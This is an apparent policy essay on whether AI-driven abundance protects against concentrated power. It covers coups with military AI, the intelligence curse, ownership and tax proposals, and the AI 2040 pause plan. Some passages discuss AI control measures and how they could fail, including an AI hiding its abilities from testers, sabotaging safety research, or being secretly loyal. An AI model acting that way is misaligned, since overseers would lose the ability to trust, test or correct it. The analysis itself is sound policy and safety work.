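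A company that was building half of the world's industry could not hide it, and its factories could be converted to make weapons, so governments would have strong reasons to intervene. They could break up the company, seize its data centres or refuse it land and electricity. The company could resist more easily if it had already made the government dependent on its services, but a company with that much influence over a government might not need to outgrow the rest of the economy to take power.

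### Control of space

Expanding into space could make a country's temporary economic lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that industrialised the solar system could dwarf every economy on earth. Without space, a country with 90% of world output would eventually run out of new technologies to discover, and the others would catch up. If it claimed 90% of the solar system before then, they might never catch up. Space would not increase the leader's share if countries claimed it in proportion to their output, since a country with 60% of output would still have 60% afterwards.

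A country may be able to block rivals from space before it can use the resources there. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, perhaps with orbiting interceptors like those planned for the Golden Dome missile defence system. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

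Taking power before the transition is complete would require rockets and weapons, but not a fully automated economy. Exploiting the solar system on a large scale would require robots that can mine, build and repair in space, so it would come after the transition or very near its end.

### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial explosion. Such a government can approve factories quickly and make its people consume less. In Binder's calculations, a fully automated economy doubles roughly every year if it reinvests everything it can, but every 20 months if it reinvests half of its output. Over five years, the first economy grows about 32-fold and the second eightfold. A democracy that reinvested half of its output would therefore lose a fourfold lead in output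 over an authoritarian rival that reinvested everything it could.

This exaggerates the difference, because no government can suppress all consumption and democracies have also reinvested heavily in wartime. Still, China already installs most of the world's new industrial robots, and it can build a factory in well under a year.

History gives some reasons for doubt. Roser argues that comparing the growth of the fastest-growing autocracies with that of rich democracies is misleading, because those autocracies were mostly catching up, which is easier than growing at the technological frontier. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* observes that large, complex modern economies tend to be democratic, and that the richest autocracies are mostly small countries that export natural resources. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2022) noted that China grew by over 8%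 a year from 1980 to 2019 and began to develop its own technology, but he saw mounting signs of stagnation.

Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes how China's leaders kept political control while educating their workforce, attracting foreign investment and letting scientists take part in research abroad. This challenges the idea that rulers must choose between tight control, which would cause stagnation, and freedom, which might bring them down.

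Advanced AI could weaken the older arguments further. If freedom helps growth mainly because inventive people need it, an autocracy with inventive machines needs free people less. Rulers who live off oil can already prosper without much help from their citizens, and a fully automated economy would put other rulers in a similar position. But one person's bad decision can do more damage in a fast-growing economy, and an autocracy has fewer ways to correct it. It is plausible that autocracies would be better at building known kinds of factories, but much less certain that they would be better at deciding what to build.

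### Which routes can come early?

In the table, "before" means while people still do most of the economy's work, and "during" means while machines are taking it over.

| Route to power | What machines must already do | Earliest time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming lead in AI | AI research | Before | Close rivals, shared access |
| Manipulated information | Give widely used advice | Before | Independent sources |
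| Coup with military AI | Much of the fighting | Before or during | Law-following AI, human troops |
| Secretly loyal AI | Key military or government work | Before or during | Audits, security |
| Locking rivals out of space | Some launch and defence work | During | Retaliation |
| Country or bloc outgrows the world | Most work within its borders | Late during | Imitation, trade, war |
| Company outgrows the world | Nearly all work in its own factories | Late during | Government action |
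| Taking most of the solar system | Industry in space | After | Rival claims |

The routes to power that need the fewest machines can come early. Military AI could spread before the rest of the economy changes if governments fear one another, or later if generals are slow to trust it.

### Can competition prevent all of them?

A sceptic might say that no group can take lasting control while several firms and states compete. Customers can leave a company that raises its prices or misuses its AI, and if one country pulls ahead, others copy it. Most people in power would lose from an extreme concentration of power, so they have good reason to resist it, and Hadshar accepts that ordinary regulation might be enough. An intelligence explosion might also stall, and then the laggards would catch up.

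This argument is a strong reason to doubt that one firm or country could outgrow the rest of the world. It would have to go a long time without being copied, and competition between AI companies spreads the technology even when their own government would prefer to keep it at home. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends reinforcing this spread by placing data centres and parts of the chip supply chain in many democratic countries.

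Competition offers less protection against an overwhelming lead in AI when AI research speeds up, because a rival that stays six months behind can still fall further behind in ability. A six-month gap equals a year and a half of progress at the old pace if research moves three times as fast, and five years if it moves ten times as fast.

Competition between states offers almost no protection against a coup inside one of them. China's AI, for example, would not stop an American president from surrounding Congress with robots. Rivalry can even help the plotters, because governments that fear losing may deploy military AI before testing it properly. If coups succeeded in several countries, their rulers would still compete with one another, but the people in each country would have lost control of their government.

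A government could buy its military AI from several companies so that no single developer could build a secret loyalty into all of it. This would protect the government from the companies, but it would not protect citizens from an official who lawfully commands all the systems. Hadshar also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by officials easier. The most important checks against an early coup are therefore those inside each state, such as courts, legislatures and soldiers who can refuse an order.

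## Does abundance protect people from concentrated power?

Abundance might strengthen or weaken the restraints on powerful people, and the case for having it first depends on which effect is stronger. Prosperous people can pay for lawyers and newspapers and have more time for politics, and rulers have less reason to rob their neighbours if everyone is getting richer. But if machines produce the wealth, their owners no longer depend on other people's work, and people might be less able to restrain them by refusing to work. Soldiers, for example, can restrain a ruler by refusing an order, but only while the ruler needs soldiers.

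### When a larger total makes conquest a bad bet

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024) that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce greed and conflict, even if a larger share for one side still means a smaller share for the other. In a 2018 talk on the same idea, he considered a thousandfold increase in resources, which would make cooperating a safer way to become much better off than fighting.

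A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two rivals each hold half the world's resources, and doubling their wealth is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. If they cooperate, total resources grow *G*-fold and each keeps half. If one attacks, it has a probability *p* of taking everything, and otherwise it ends up no richer than today. Attacking pays only if

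*p* > ln *G* / ln 2*G*.

| Growth in total resources | Chance of victory at which an attack starts to pay |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% |
| Tenfold | 77% |
| Thousandfold | 91% |
| Millionfold | 95% |

The result depends on what leaders want. A leader who values every extra dollar equally would have about a 50% chance of attacking, whether resources grew tenfold or a millionfold. A leader who only wants to outrank everyone else gains nothing from growth that both sides share.

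AI could also make victory more likely. If one country's AI gave it a 95% chance of disarming its rival, attacking would be worth the risk in this example even with thousandfold growth.

Drexler adds the condition that people must understand the prospects in advance. The argument therefore supports credible forecasts and early negotiations more than getting rich first. It would be weak if leaders discovered how much they could gain from cooperation only after one of them had attacked.

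### The price of keeping everyone comfortable

Abundance also makes generosity cheap. Giving all 8.2 billion people $94,400 a year, today's American output per person, would cost about $774 trillion, or 3.7 times what the world now produces. If world output rose tenfold, this would cost 37% of it, slightly more than the share the average rich country collects in tax. The cost would fall to 3.7% of output after a hundredfold rise, and to 0.7%, the United Nations' target for foreign aid, once output had grown about 530-fold.

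Most rich countries miss that target today, so we can't assume people will give just because giving is cheap. Still, ending poverty would take far less goodwill in a very rich world than in this one.

Richer people should also be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as ever. Suppose a year of life is worth four years of consumption at today's incomes. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, then after a tenfold rise a year of life is worth 4 + ln 10, or about 6.3, years of consumption at the new level. People would then pay almost 16 times as much money to avoid the same risk of death, which is about a 58% larger share of their income.

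But whoever controls the money decides which dangers to guard against. A government could pay for independent tests of AI systems, or for drones to protect itself from its own citizens.

### Do rich democracies survive because they are rich?

The strongest historical evidence for putting abundance first is that rich democracies rarely collapse. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 in *Modernization* (1997). No democracy fell in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. In countries below $1,000, a democracy's expected lifespan was about eight years. Przeworski and Limongi argued that wealth helped countries stay democratic once they had become so, but they did not find that growth reliably turned dictatorships into democracies.

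The income threshold is in 1985 dollars. American prices have roughly tripled since then, so it would now be about $18,000, well below the world average of $25,700. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that much of the world has already reached the income at which democracies stopped collapsing. Another tenfold rise in income might protect countries that are still poor, but little here suggests that it would make a rich democracy safer. Wealth also doesn't rule out a slower decline. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary, which was well above the threshold, was no longer a full democracy.

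Rich countries might be democratic for reasons other than their wealth. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues tested this with data from 1960 to 2000, using a democracy score from 0 to 1. When they compared countries with one another, a country with twice the income of another scored about 0.05 higher on average five years later, after adjusting for earlier scores. When they added country fixed effects, which essentially compare each country with its own past, the difference fell to less than 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that events centuries ago had probably set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. In a 2009 follow-up, they also found no link between income and the survival of democracies after adjusting for lasting differences between countries.

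Others have disputed this. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), Carles Boix used data going back to the early nineteenth century and found that income did promote democracy, even with country fixed effects. A few decades may be too short for growth to change a country's politics. In a 2014 comment on *Income and Democracy*, Matteo Cervellati, Florian Jung and colleagues found that higher income went with less democracy in former colonies and more democracy elsewhere, a difference concealed by the average across all countries.

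Wealth probably helps some democracies survive, but the effect is uncertain and depends on a country's institutions. It might also not hold in an automated economy, because in nearly all of these countries people became richer as their work became more valuable. If democracy survived because skilled workers could organise and governments needed their taxes, wealth produced by machines may not protect it.

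### Rich states that don't need taxpayers

Political scientists call a government a *rentier state* if it gets its money largely from oil or other resources instead of from taxes on its people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use these states to predict how governments will behave once AI does most of the work.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

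Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who face a credible threat share the wealth to stay in power, while those who feel safe have less reason to. If they are right, people in Oman became healthier because their ruler feared they would revolt.

Norway shows that a government can share resource wealth without such a threat. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue, close to the roughly one-third that mining provides in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching this share to see whether AI is having the same effect as oil, but the share alone would barely distinguish Norway from Congo.

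Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it discovered oil. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. This evidence favours building good institutions before the wealth arrives over relying on the wealth to build them.

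Researchers disagree about how much oil harms politics. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to produce dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their countries' oil industries in the 1970s, and that the harm appeared only afterwards. If they are right, AI's effect on politics will depend on who collects the profits as well as how large they are.

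### How people could lose leverage as the economy grows

Drago and Laine call their prediction the *intelligence curse*: once powerful organisations have AI that can replace workers, they lose their reasons to invest in people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe much the same process without assuming that anyone sets out to seize power. It has five steps:

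1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at their jobs. In Drago and Laine's example, set in 2030, an AI does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Companies first stop hiring, then dismiss people, because competitors that do so would otherwise undercut them.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, chips, land and energy. Wages now make up about 60% of American output, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, largely with money they earn. As wages fall, so does people's influence over what companies produce.
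3. Governments come to depend on taxing AI companies. Corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If they provided most of it, a finance minister would gain more from another data centre than from another school.
4. Refusing to cooperate stops working. A strike does little damage if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and a government with automated police and soldiers can survive disobedience that would once have brought it down.
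5. People keep their formal rights but have little with which to defend them. They can vote against a government, but they can no longer make it costly for the government to ignore the result.

In this account, abundance brings the danger of concentrated power with it, because the machines that make goods plentiful also make workers, taxpayers and soldiers unnecessary. A country could grow steadily richer as this happens.

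Technology has shifted power like this before. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so power spread more widely. Advanced AI might resemble bronze if a few companies control the best systems, or iron if everyone can run a good one at home.

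Laine also argues that AI will make money more powerful. Today even billionaires struggle to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Anyone with enough chips can copy an AI engineer, so the better-funded company would usually win. People who start with little would then lose their main way of overtaking those who start with a lot.

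Even in the good version of this future, politics might stop changing. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, quotes Laine's best case, a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Everyone lives well there, but people without capital have almost no chance of affecting the wider world.

Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative disempowerment*, in which people are rich but have less and less say, and *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. If a family's income rose tenfold while the price of energy rose twentyfold, the family could afford only half as much energy. Films, medical advice and conversation might cost almost nothing in the same economy.

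The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), doubts that abundance would arrive at all in the worst case. Historically, the rich have needed other people's labour, which gave them a reason to support schools and welfare. Carvalho argues that they would have no such reason to support a basic income for people whose labour they didn't need. People who expected AI to outdo them might also stop learning difficult skills, and output could shrink. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Shrinking output is hard to reconcile with an economy in which robots build more robots, but the argument is a useful warning that concentrated power could prevent abundance as well as capture it.

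### Why people might keep more power than this implies

The policy researcher Séb Krier objected in 2026 that this argument treats capital ownership as the only thing that matters. People without capital can still vote, sue, publish, organise and hold public office. Poor citizens have often won rights from the rich. Drago and Laine could answer that the poor won those rights when the rich needed their labour and feared their numbers. That answer has some force, but it doesn't show that every right would disappear if those conditions did.

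In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), an Epoch AI review of proposals, Phil Trammell and Anson Ho point to better evidence against the intelligence curse. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But pensioners have protections that people in a fully automated society might lack. They have already worked and paid taxes, their children still do, and today's workers expect to need pensions themselves. Payments to people who have been severely disabled from birth are a closer parallel. They show that compassion can sustain support for people with no economic leverage, but these recipients are a minority, whereas nearly everyone would need the money after full automation.

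*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters might interrupt that progress. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, expects that voters would be furious at being shut out of an AI boom and might stop it from arriving. Hall guesses that a serious backlash would begin once American unemployment rose by two percentage points and the public blamed AI. Past elections suggest that the president's party would then lose about two percentage points of the vote, enough to have changed the result in 2024.

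A backlash at that stage would come while most people still had jobs, and so before they had lost most of their leverage. It would come too late if AI automated work within a single election cycle, or if someone had already used AI to take control.

Even a selfish ruler might share wealth to prevent a revolt. Suppose the ruler would lose everything in a revolt, and giving everyone today's average output would prevent one. If the economy has grown *G*-fold, these payments take 1/*G* of output, so the ruler gains by making them whenever the chance of a revolt without them is above 1/*G*. This threshold is 10% after tenfold growth and 1% after hundredfold growth.

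Abundance makes it cheaper for rulers to pay people enough to keep them content, but automated policing makes discontent less dangerous to rulers. If surveillance cut the chance of a revolt from 20% to 0.5%, the payments would no longer be worthwhile until the economy had grown 200-fold. Whether rulers share depends on whether the cost of sharing falls faster than the risk of refusing. Even if they did share, recipients would have no say in whether the payments continued, so their comfort would not amount to shared abundance.

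### Who could cut people off?

Sharing ownership before AI replaces workers might break the chain at its second step, because people who lost their wages would receive profits instead. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and businesses that produce the income. The table follows their order and also shows who could stop the benefits.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who could stop it |
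|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | The government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from capital the state owns | Whoever controls the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with votes | A government that can rewrite or ignore property law |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and devices that can shut down some machines | Anyone able to disable the switches |

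A basic income would support people financially but give them little leverage over their government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could even weaken their political position. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. If citizens instead depend on the government's payments, the government gains leverage over them. An official who wanted to end a protest could threaten to stop the protesters' payments.

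Shares are harder to take away because a shareholder can go to court. They also keep paying if the company moves abroad, as long as somebody enforces the owner's rights there. But people who need money quickly may sell their shares cheaply. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, and a few oligarchs soon controlled many of the most valuable companies. Trammell and Ho note that governments could restrict sales of basic capital for this reason.

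The kill switch is meant to let people stop production by turning off machines, as they once could by going on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that mechanisms for destroying critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. A hacker could trigger thousands of switches at once, and a citizen could shut down machines that a hospital needs. The proposal still shows that, to regain the leverage their labour used to give them, people would need to be able to inflict losses without permission from the authorities they opposed.

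*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. One reason is that people consume part of what their capital produces, while an AI-run business can reinvest everything.

Suppose people own 99% of the world's machines and reinvest half of the output, while AI systems control the other 1% and reinvest all of it. Under Binder's growth figures for a fully automated economy, the people's machines would double every 20 months and the AI systems' machines every year. The AI systems would control half of the total after about 17 years. People would be very rich by then, with about a thousand times as many machines as they had at the start, but they would lose their majority.

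Governments could prevent this by forbidding AI systems from holding property for their own purposes. But the same arithmetic applies if a few people reinvest nearly everything while everyone else spends half, and that would be harder to forbid.

### Where the money would come from

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines how capable AI must be for its profits to pay for a basic income if it takes every job and creates no new ones. The answer shows whether a society could afford the payments, but governments would still have to collect the money while their main source of revenue shrank.

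Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the problem into two stages. While people are still the main consumers, a government could replace taxes on wages with taxes on consumption. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. Taxing what people consume would then raise too little, and the government would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since taking more today leaves less to grow for tomorrow, and find that the best tax rate depends on how patient people are.

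For example, suppose AI businesses are worth $100 trillion, earn 30% a year and reinvest whatever they don't pay in tax. Taxing half their profits raises $15 trillion in the first year and lets them grow by 15% a year. Taxing a tenth raises only $3 trillion in the first year but lets them grow by 27% a year. After about 16 years, the lower rate raises more each year.

A patient society that trusted its government would lean towards the lower rate. But people who expected to lose control of the government within 16 years would do better to take the larger payments now, and perhaps spend them on things that are hard to confiscate. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a reason to share the gains earlier, even if this slows growth.

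The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a wealth fund for Americans would leave out nearly everyone. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a surcharge on the use of AI at the point of sale, which would let governments collect revenue where customers use AI, even if the company and its data centres are abroad. Kenya, for instance, could tax an American AI's work for Kenyan firms. But Kenya would be in a weak position if the American company threatened to withdraw and Kenyan hospitals couldn't run without its systems.

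### Can anyone settle the terms in advance?

AI companies have started to propose policies themselves. Hall says OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week at full pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Anthropic has suggested wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers.

Hall doubts that such offers can settle the matter. Major American social contracts came out of political conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers occupied factories and his rivals promised something more radical. The public also has little reason to see an offer from the companies causing the disruption as a fair agreement. If many people lost their jobs, they would probably demand much more than the companies have offered, including bans on AI in some industries.

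Companies also may not keep their promises to share the wealth. OpenAI originally limited its investors' profits so that, if AI came to dominate the economy, gains above the limit would go to the world. Drago and Laine observe that by April 2025 the company was already changing its structure to remove those limits. It did this long before it had any enormous profits to share. A windfall clause, in which a company commits to give away part of any extraordinary profits, would be just as vulnerable unless outsiders could enforce it.

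Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful for as long as possible. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later to give each person AI agents that earn money for them. This would give people time to acquire property and strengthen democratic institutions while employers and governments still needed them. Drago and Laine concede that the plan can't work indefinitely. It also depends on companies passing up cheaper machines, which Drago and Laine themselves argue competing companies will seldom do.

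Hall instead proposes agreeing on a trigger now and leaving the larger bargain until people know how AI is affecting them. AI companies might commit to share profits and compensate workers if unemployment reached a certain level. This resembles the case of Norway, which was protected because it had working institutions before it knew how much oil it would have to share.

If the payments depended on the unemployment rate, millions of people could lose their livelihoods without triggering them, because statisticians don't count people who have given up looking for work as unemployed. Hall cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists expected American unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly, with a larger eventual fall in the share of adults working or looking for work. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would include these losses.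 Someone would still have to show that AI caused them, which neither governments nor companies can yet do with any precision. A company that disputed the figures might delay payment for years, and if the transition were short, people could lose the power to collect before the dispute was over.

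## Can dangerous AI be held back until abundance arrives, and is the wait worth it?

If people lose their bargaining power once machines can do their jobs, they need time to settle the terms first. *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an international deal delays superintelligence, is the most detailed plan for gaining that time. Under the plan, called Plan A, the world would pause AI development for several years when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, use that AI to become extremely rich, and only then go on to superintelligence.

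### An agreement between rivals

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race to develop AI. Without that deal, the project says, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Neither government has to trust the other, because each country's auditors could check what the other's data centres were doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments could order all of them to sell only to licensed data centres. Inspectors would find existing chips from sales records and from the enormous amount of electricity large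 data centres use. The authors expect them to trace 98.5% of these chips. The auditors would need monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, estimate that the first batch of equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Governments then raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same rate in both countries until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at the level of top human geniuses. Ordinary companies still train and sell the AI, but they have to publish their research, including the values they train into their models. Conversations with customers stay private. Because the leading companies can't keep their research secret or pull further ahead, the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch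 up.

Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate everyone else's jobs first and their own last. At the moment they are doing roughly the reverse.

### Getting rich under a ceiling

The economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries agree not to double their output more than once a year, and they enforce this by limiting computing power and trading permits for it. One reason for the growth limit is that unequal growth could restart the arms race. Alexander calculates that if American output grew by 150% a year and Chinese output by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years.

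In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, raising average output per person from $25,700 to about $5 million. If output can't more than double in a year, growing from 10 to 200 times its starting level takes at least 4.3 years. Output must therefore reach 10 times its starting level by about September 2035, more than four years before superintelligence.

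The permits fund a citizens' dividend, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend rises 64-fold in those two years, while the growth limit would let output rise only fourfold. Paying $1.6 million to 340 million Americans would cost $544 trillion, or 2.6 times what the whole world produces today. Alexander says that the dividend follows the production of computing power and that the amounts allow for extreme deflation. So the later figure probably reflects the abundance of computing power more than the number of houses the money would buy.

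Pethokoukis (2026), a columnist who favours rapid growth, argues in *Superintelligence soon* that the economic case is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. He suggests that a plainly absurd premise in a serious scenario is a reason to doubt the rest, including the policies it supports.

Economists who take AI seriously forecast far less growth. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5% a year reasonable, which would make the world only 1.5 to 1.7 times as rich in 2040 as in 2029. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth then reaches 15% a year, and at that rate output would take more than 16 years to grow tenfold.

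The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the forecasts too optimistic, but thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower. That seems right about the danger of superintelligence, which doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows, but less convincing about public support. Plan A rejects a complete shutdown of AI development partly because such a deal would probably fall apart unless people got something from it, and at 5% growth people would get much less.

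Growth figures may also be a poor way to compare the plan with its alternatives. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that, of two possible futures, we should often prefer the one in which measured output grows more slowly.

### Is there a safe capability range?

Holding back dangerous AI until abundance arrives works only if AI can be capable enough for abundance but not for a takeover. Today's AI is probably below that range. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its present abilities would still change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. A columnist in Semafor's *View* likewise thinks that present AI could support years of growth. But the internet did not make the world ten times richer, and AI that can't reliably complete half an hour of research work could hardly run an automated economy. People who want abundance first therefore have to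 let AI improve further and know when to stop.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, described a similar range that he calls a sweet spot. AI in this range can greatly improve safety research, testing and efforts to restrain dangerous development, but it can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people are taking. An AI might find flaws in other models long before it could run a copper mine, so the sweet spot probably begins well below the level of capability that abundance requires.

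Better precautions can raise the upper limit. In *AI 2040* the genius-level AIs work in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Teams of humans and deliberately hostile AIs keep testing the defences. *AI 2040* doesn't expect any of this to contain a superintelligence, so it has AI development stop below that level.

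The precautions could fail if an AI hid its abilities from its testers, or did its ordinary work well and sabotaged only the safety research. Guarding a model's files also does little to limit its influence, because these AIs would do most office work and direct robots, sending instructions to millions of workplaces. An AI that never left its data centre could still give a minister bad advice or put a hidden flaw into a factory's software. To make everyone rich, people would have to give the AI many of the outside connections that containment is supposed to restrict.

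Developers could instead try to build AI that is powerful but lacks something a takeover requires. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that powerful tools don't need all three. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely different explanations are and answer questions, but would have no goals of its own. It could suggest a drug or judge whether another AI's plan was dangerous, and people would decide what to do with the answer.

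Tools like these might be enough for abundance. In Davidson's formulas for bottlenecks, a tenfold rise in output requires AI to do between 54% and 90% of tasks, as long as there are enough machines and buildings. People could therefore keep at least a tenth of the tasks, including setting goals and approving plans.

Keeping tools from becoming agents would be hard, though. A programmer can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, and a company that did this would save the wages of the people who used to make those decisions. Even if AI systems remained obedient tools, that would do little to prevent a coup.

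### Hidden chips and broken treaties

Even if a safe range exists, someone could leave it in secret. *AI 2040* assumes that each country hides as many chips as it can, and calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion.

That estimate depends heavily on progress in algorithms. AI software has recently become three to four times as efficient each year. If it kept improving threefold a year, then within four years the hidden chips could do what all of the country's chips could do at the start. Public research would help a secret project keep up with these improvements. Alexander thinks some cheap measures could slow them, but that stopping them entirely might take authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown.

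Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, also argues that a treaty on chips would be much less effective if small clusters can train dangerous systems. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked what would happen if a secret project discovered a brain-like design. Another replied that there have rarely been sudden breakthroughs that used far less computing power than the leading systems, and saw no argument that the plan would make them more common. But limits on computing power would give researchers a new reason to look for methods that need less of it.

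The agreement could also collapse. Alexander cites the American-Russian nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A collapse could leave the world worse off than if it had never paused, because countries would have kept building data centres during the pause. Kokotajlo expects the race would restart with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, so AI would improve faster than it would have before the deal.

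One proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Countries would agree in advance that if the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centres built since it was made. This would remove the advantage of waiting for the right moment to cheat. But by the mid-2030s those data centres would be doing most of the country's work and paying for everyone's dividend. A government might hesitate to destroy them, and if its rivals expected it to hesitate, the threat would deter them much less.

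The United States and China may never reach an agreement. The authors put the chance of anything like their plan happening at 5 to 20%. They think China would accept because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. One critic quoted by Zvi thinks China would accept equality but not a deal that preserved an American lead, while another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese companies build heavily on American progress, so slower American research would slow them down too.

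Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to stop completely. He expects that people and AIs working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers, and that people would press on even when the honest answer was to back off. He thinks the best hope for the plan is that it produces evidence alarming enough to make leaders choose a shutdown. The authors sympathise with a shutdown but think too few people would support it and it wouldn't last.

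### Power and influence during the wait

A government strong enough to control every advanced chip could misuse that power. Ramez Naam calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian", though he accepts that their authors want to prevent authoritarian rule. He thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of American protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Zvi replies that free countries have accepted far heavier restrictions in wars and during the Covid pandemic.

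Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes between a pause that one country imposes on others and a pause that stops everyone. A country that can shut down other people's AI while keeping its own gains power over everyone else. Under the second kind, a form of mutual destruction, any of two to five governments could shut down large-scale computing worldwide, including its own, so a shutdown would be a poor way to get ahead.

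A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a president might take over the AI companies once voters were frightened enough, and noted that the scenario doesn't consider this. Such a takeover might be popular, and it would put the best AI under one person's authority, which the plan is supposed to prevent.

Even if nobody seizes power, people could gradually lose influence while they wait. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, about three years before superintelligence, so nearly everyone would depend on the dividend. Kokotajlo expects competition to protect them. Many companies would sell equivalent AIs and disclose how they had trained them, much as food companies list ingredients, so no company could use its AI to manipulate an election. That would address hidden manipulation, but people would still depend on the dividend.

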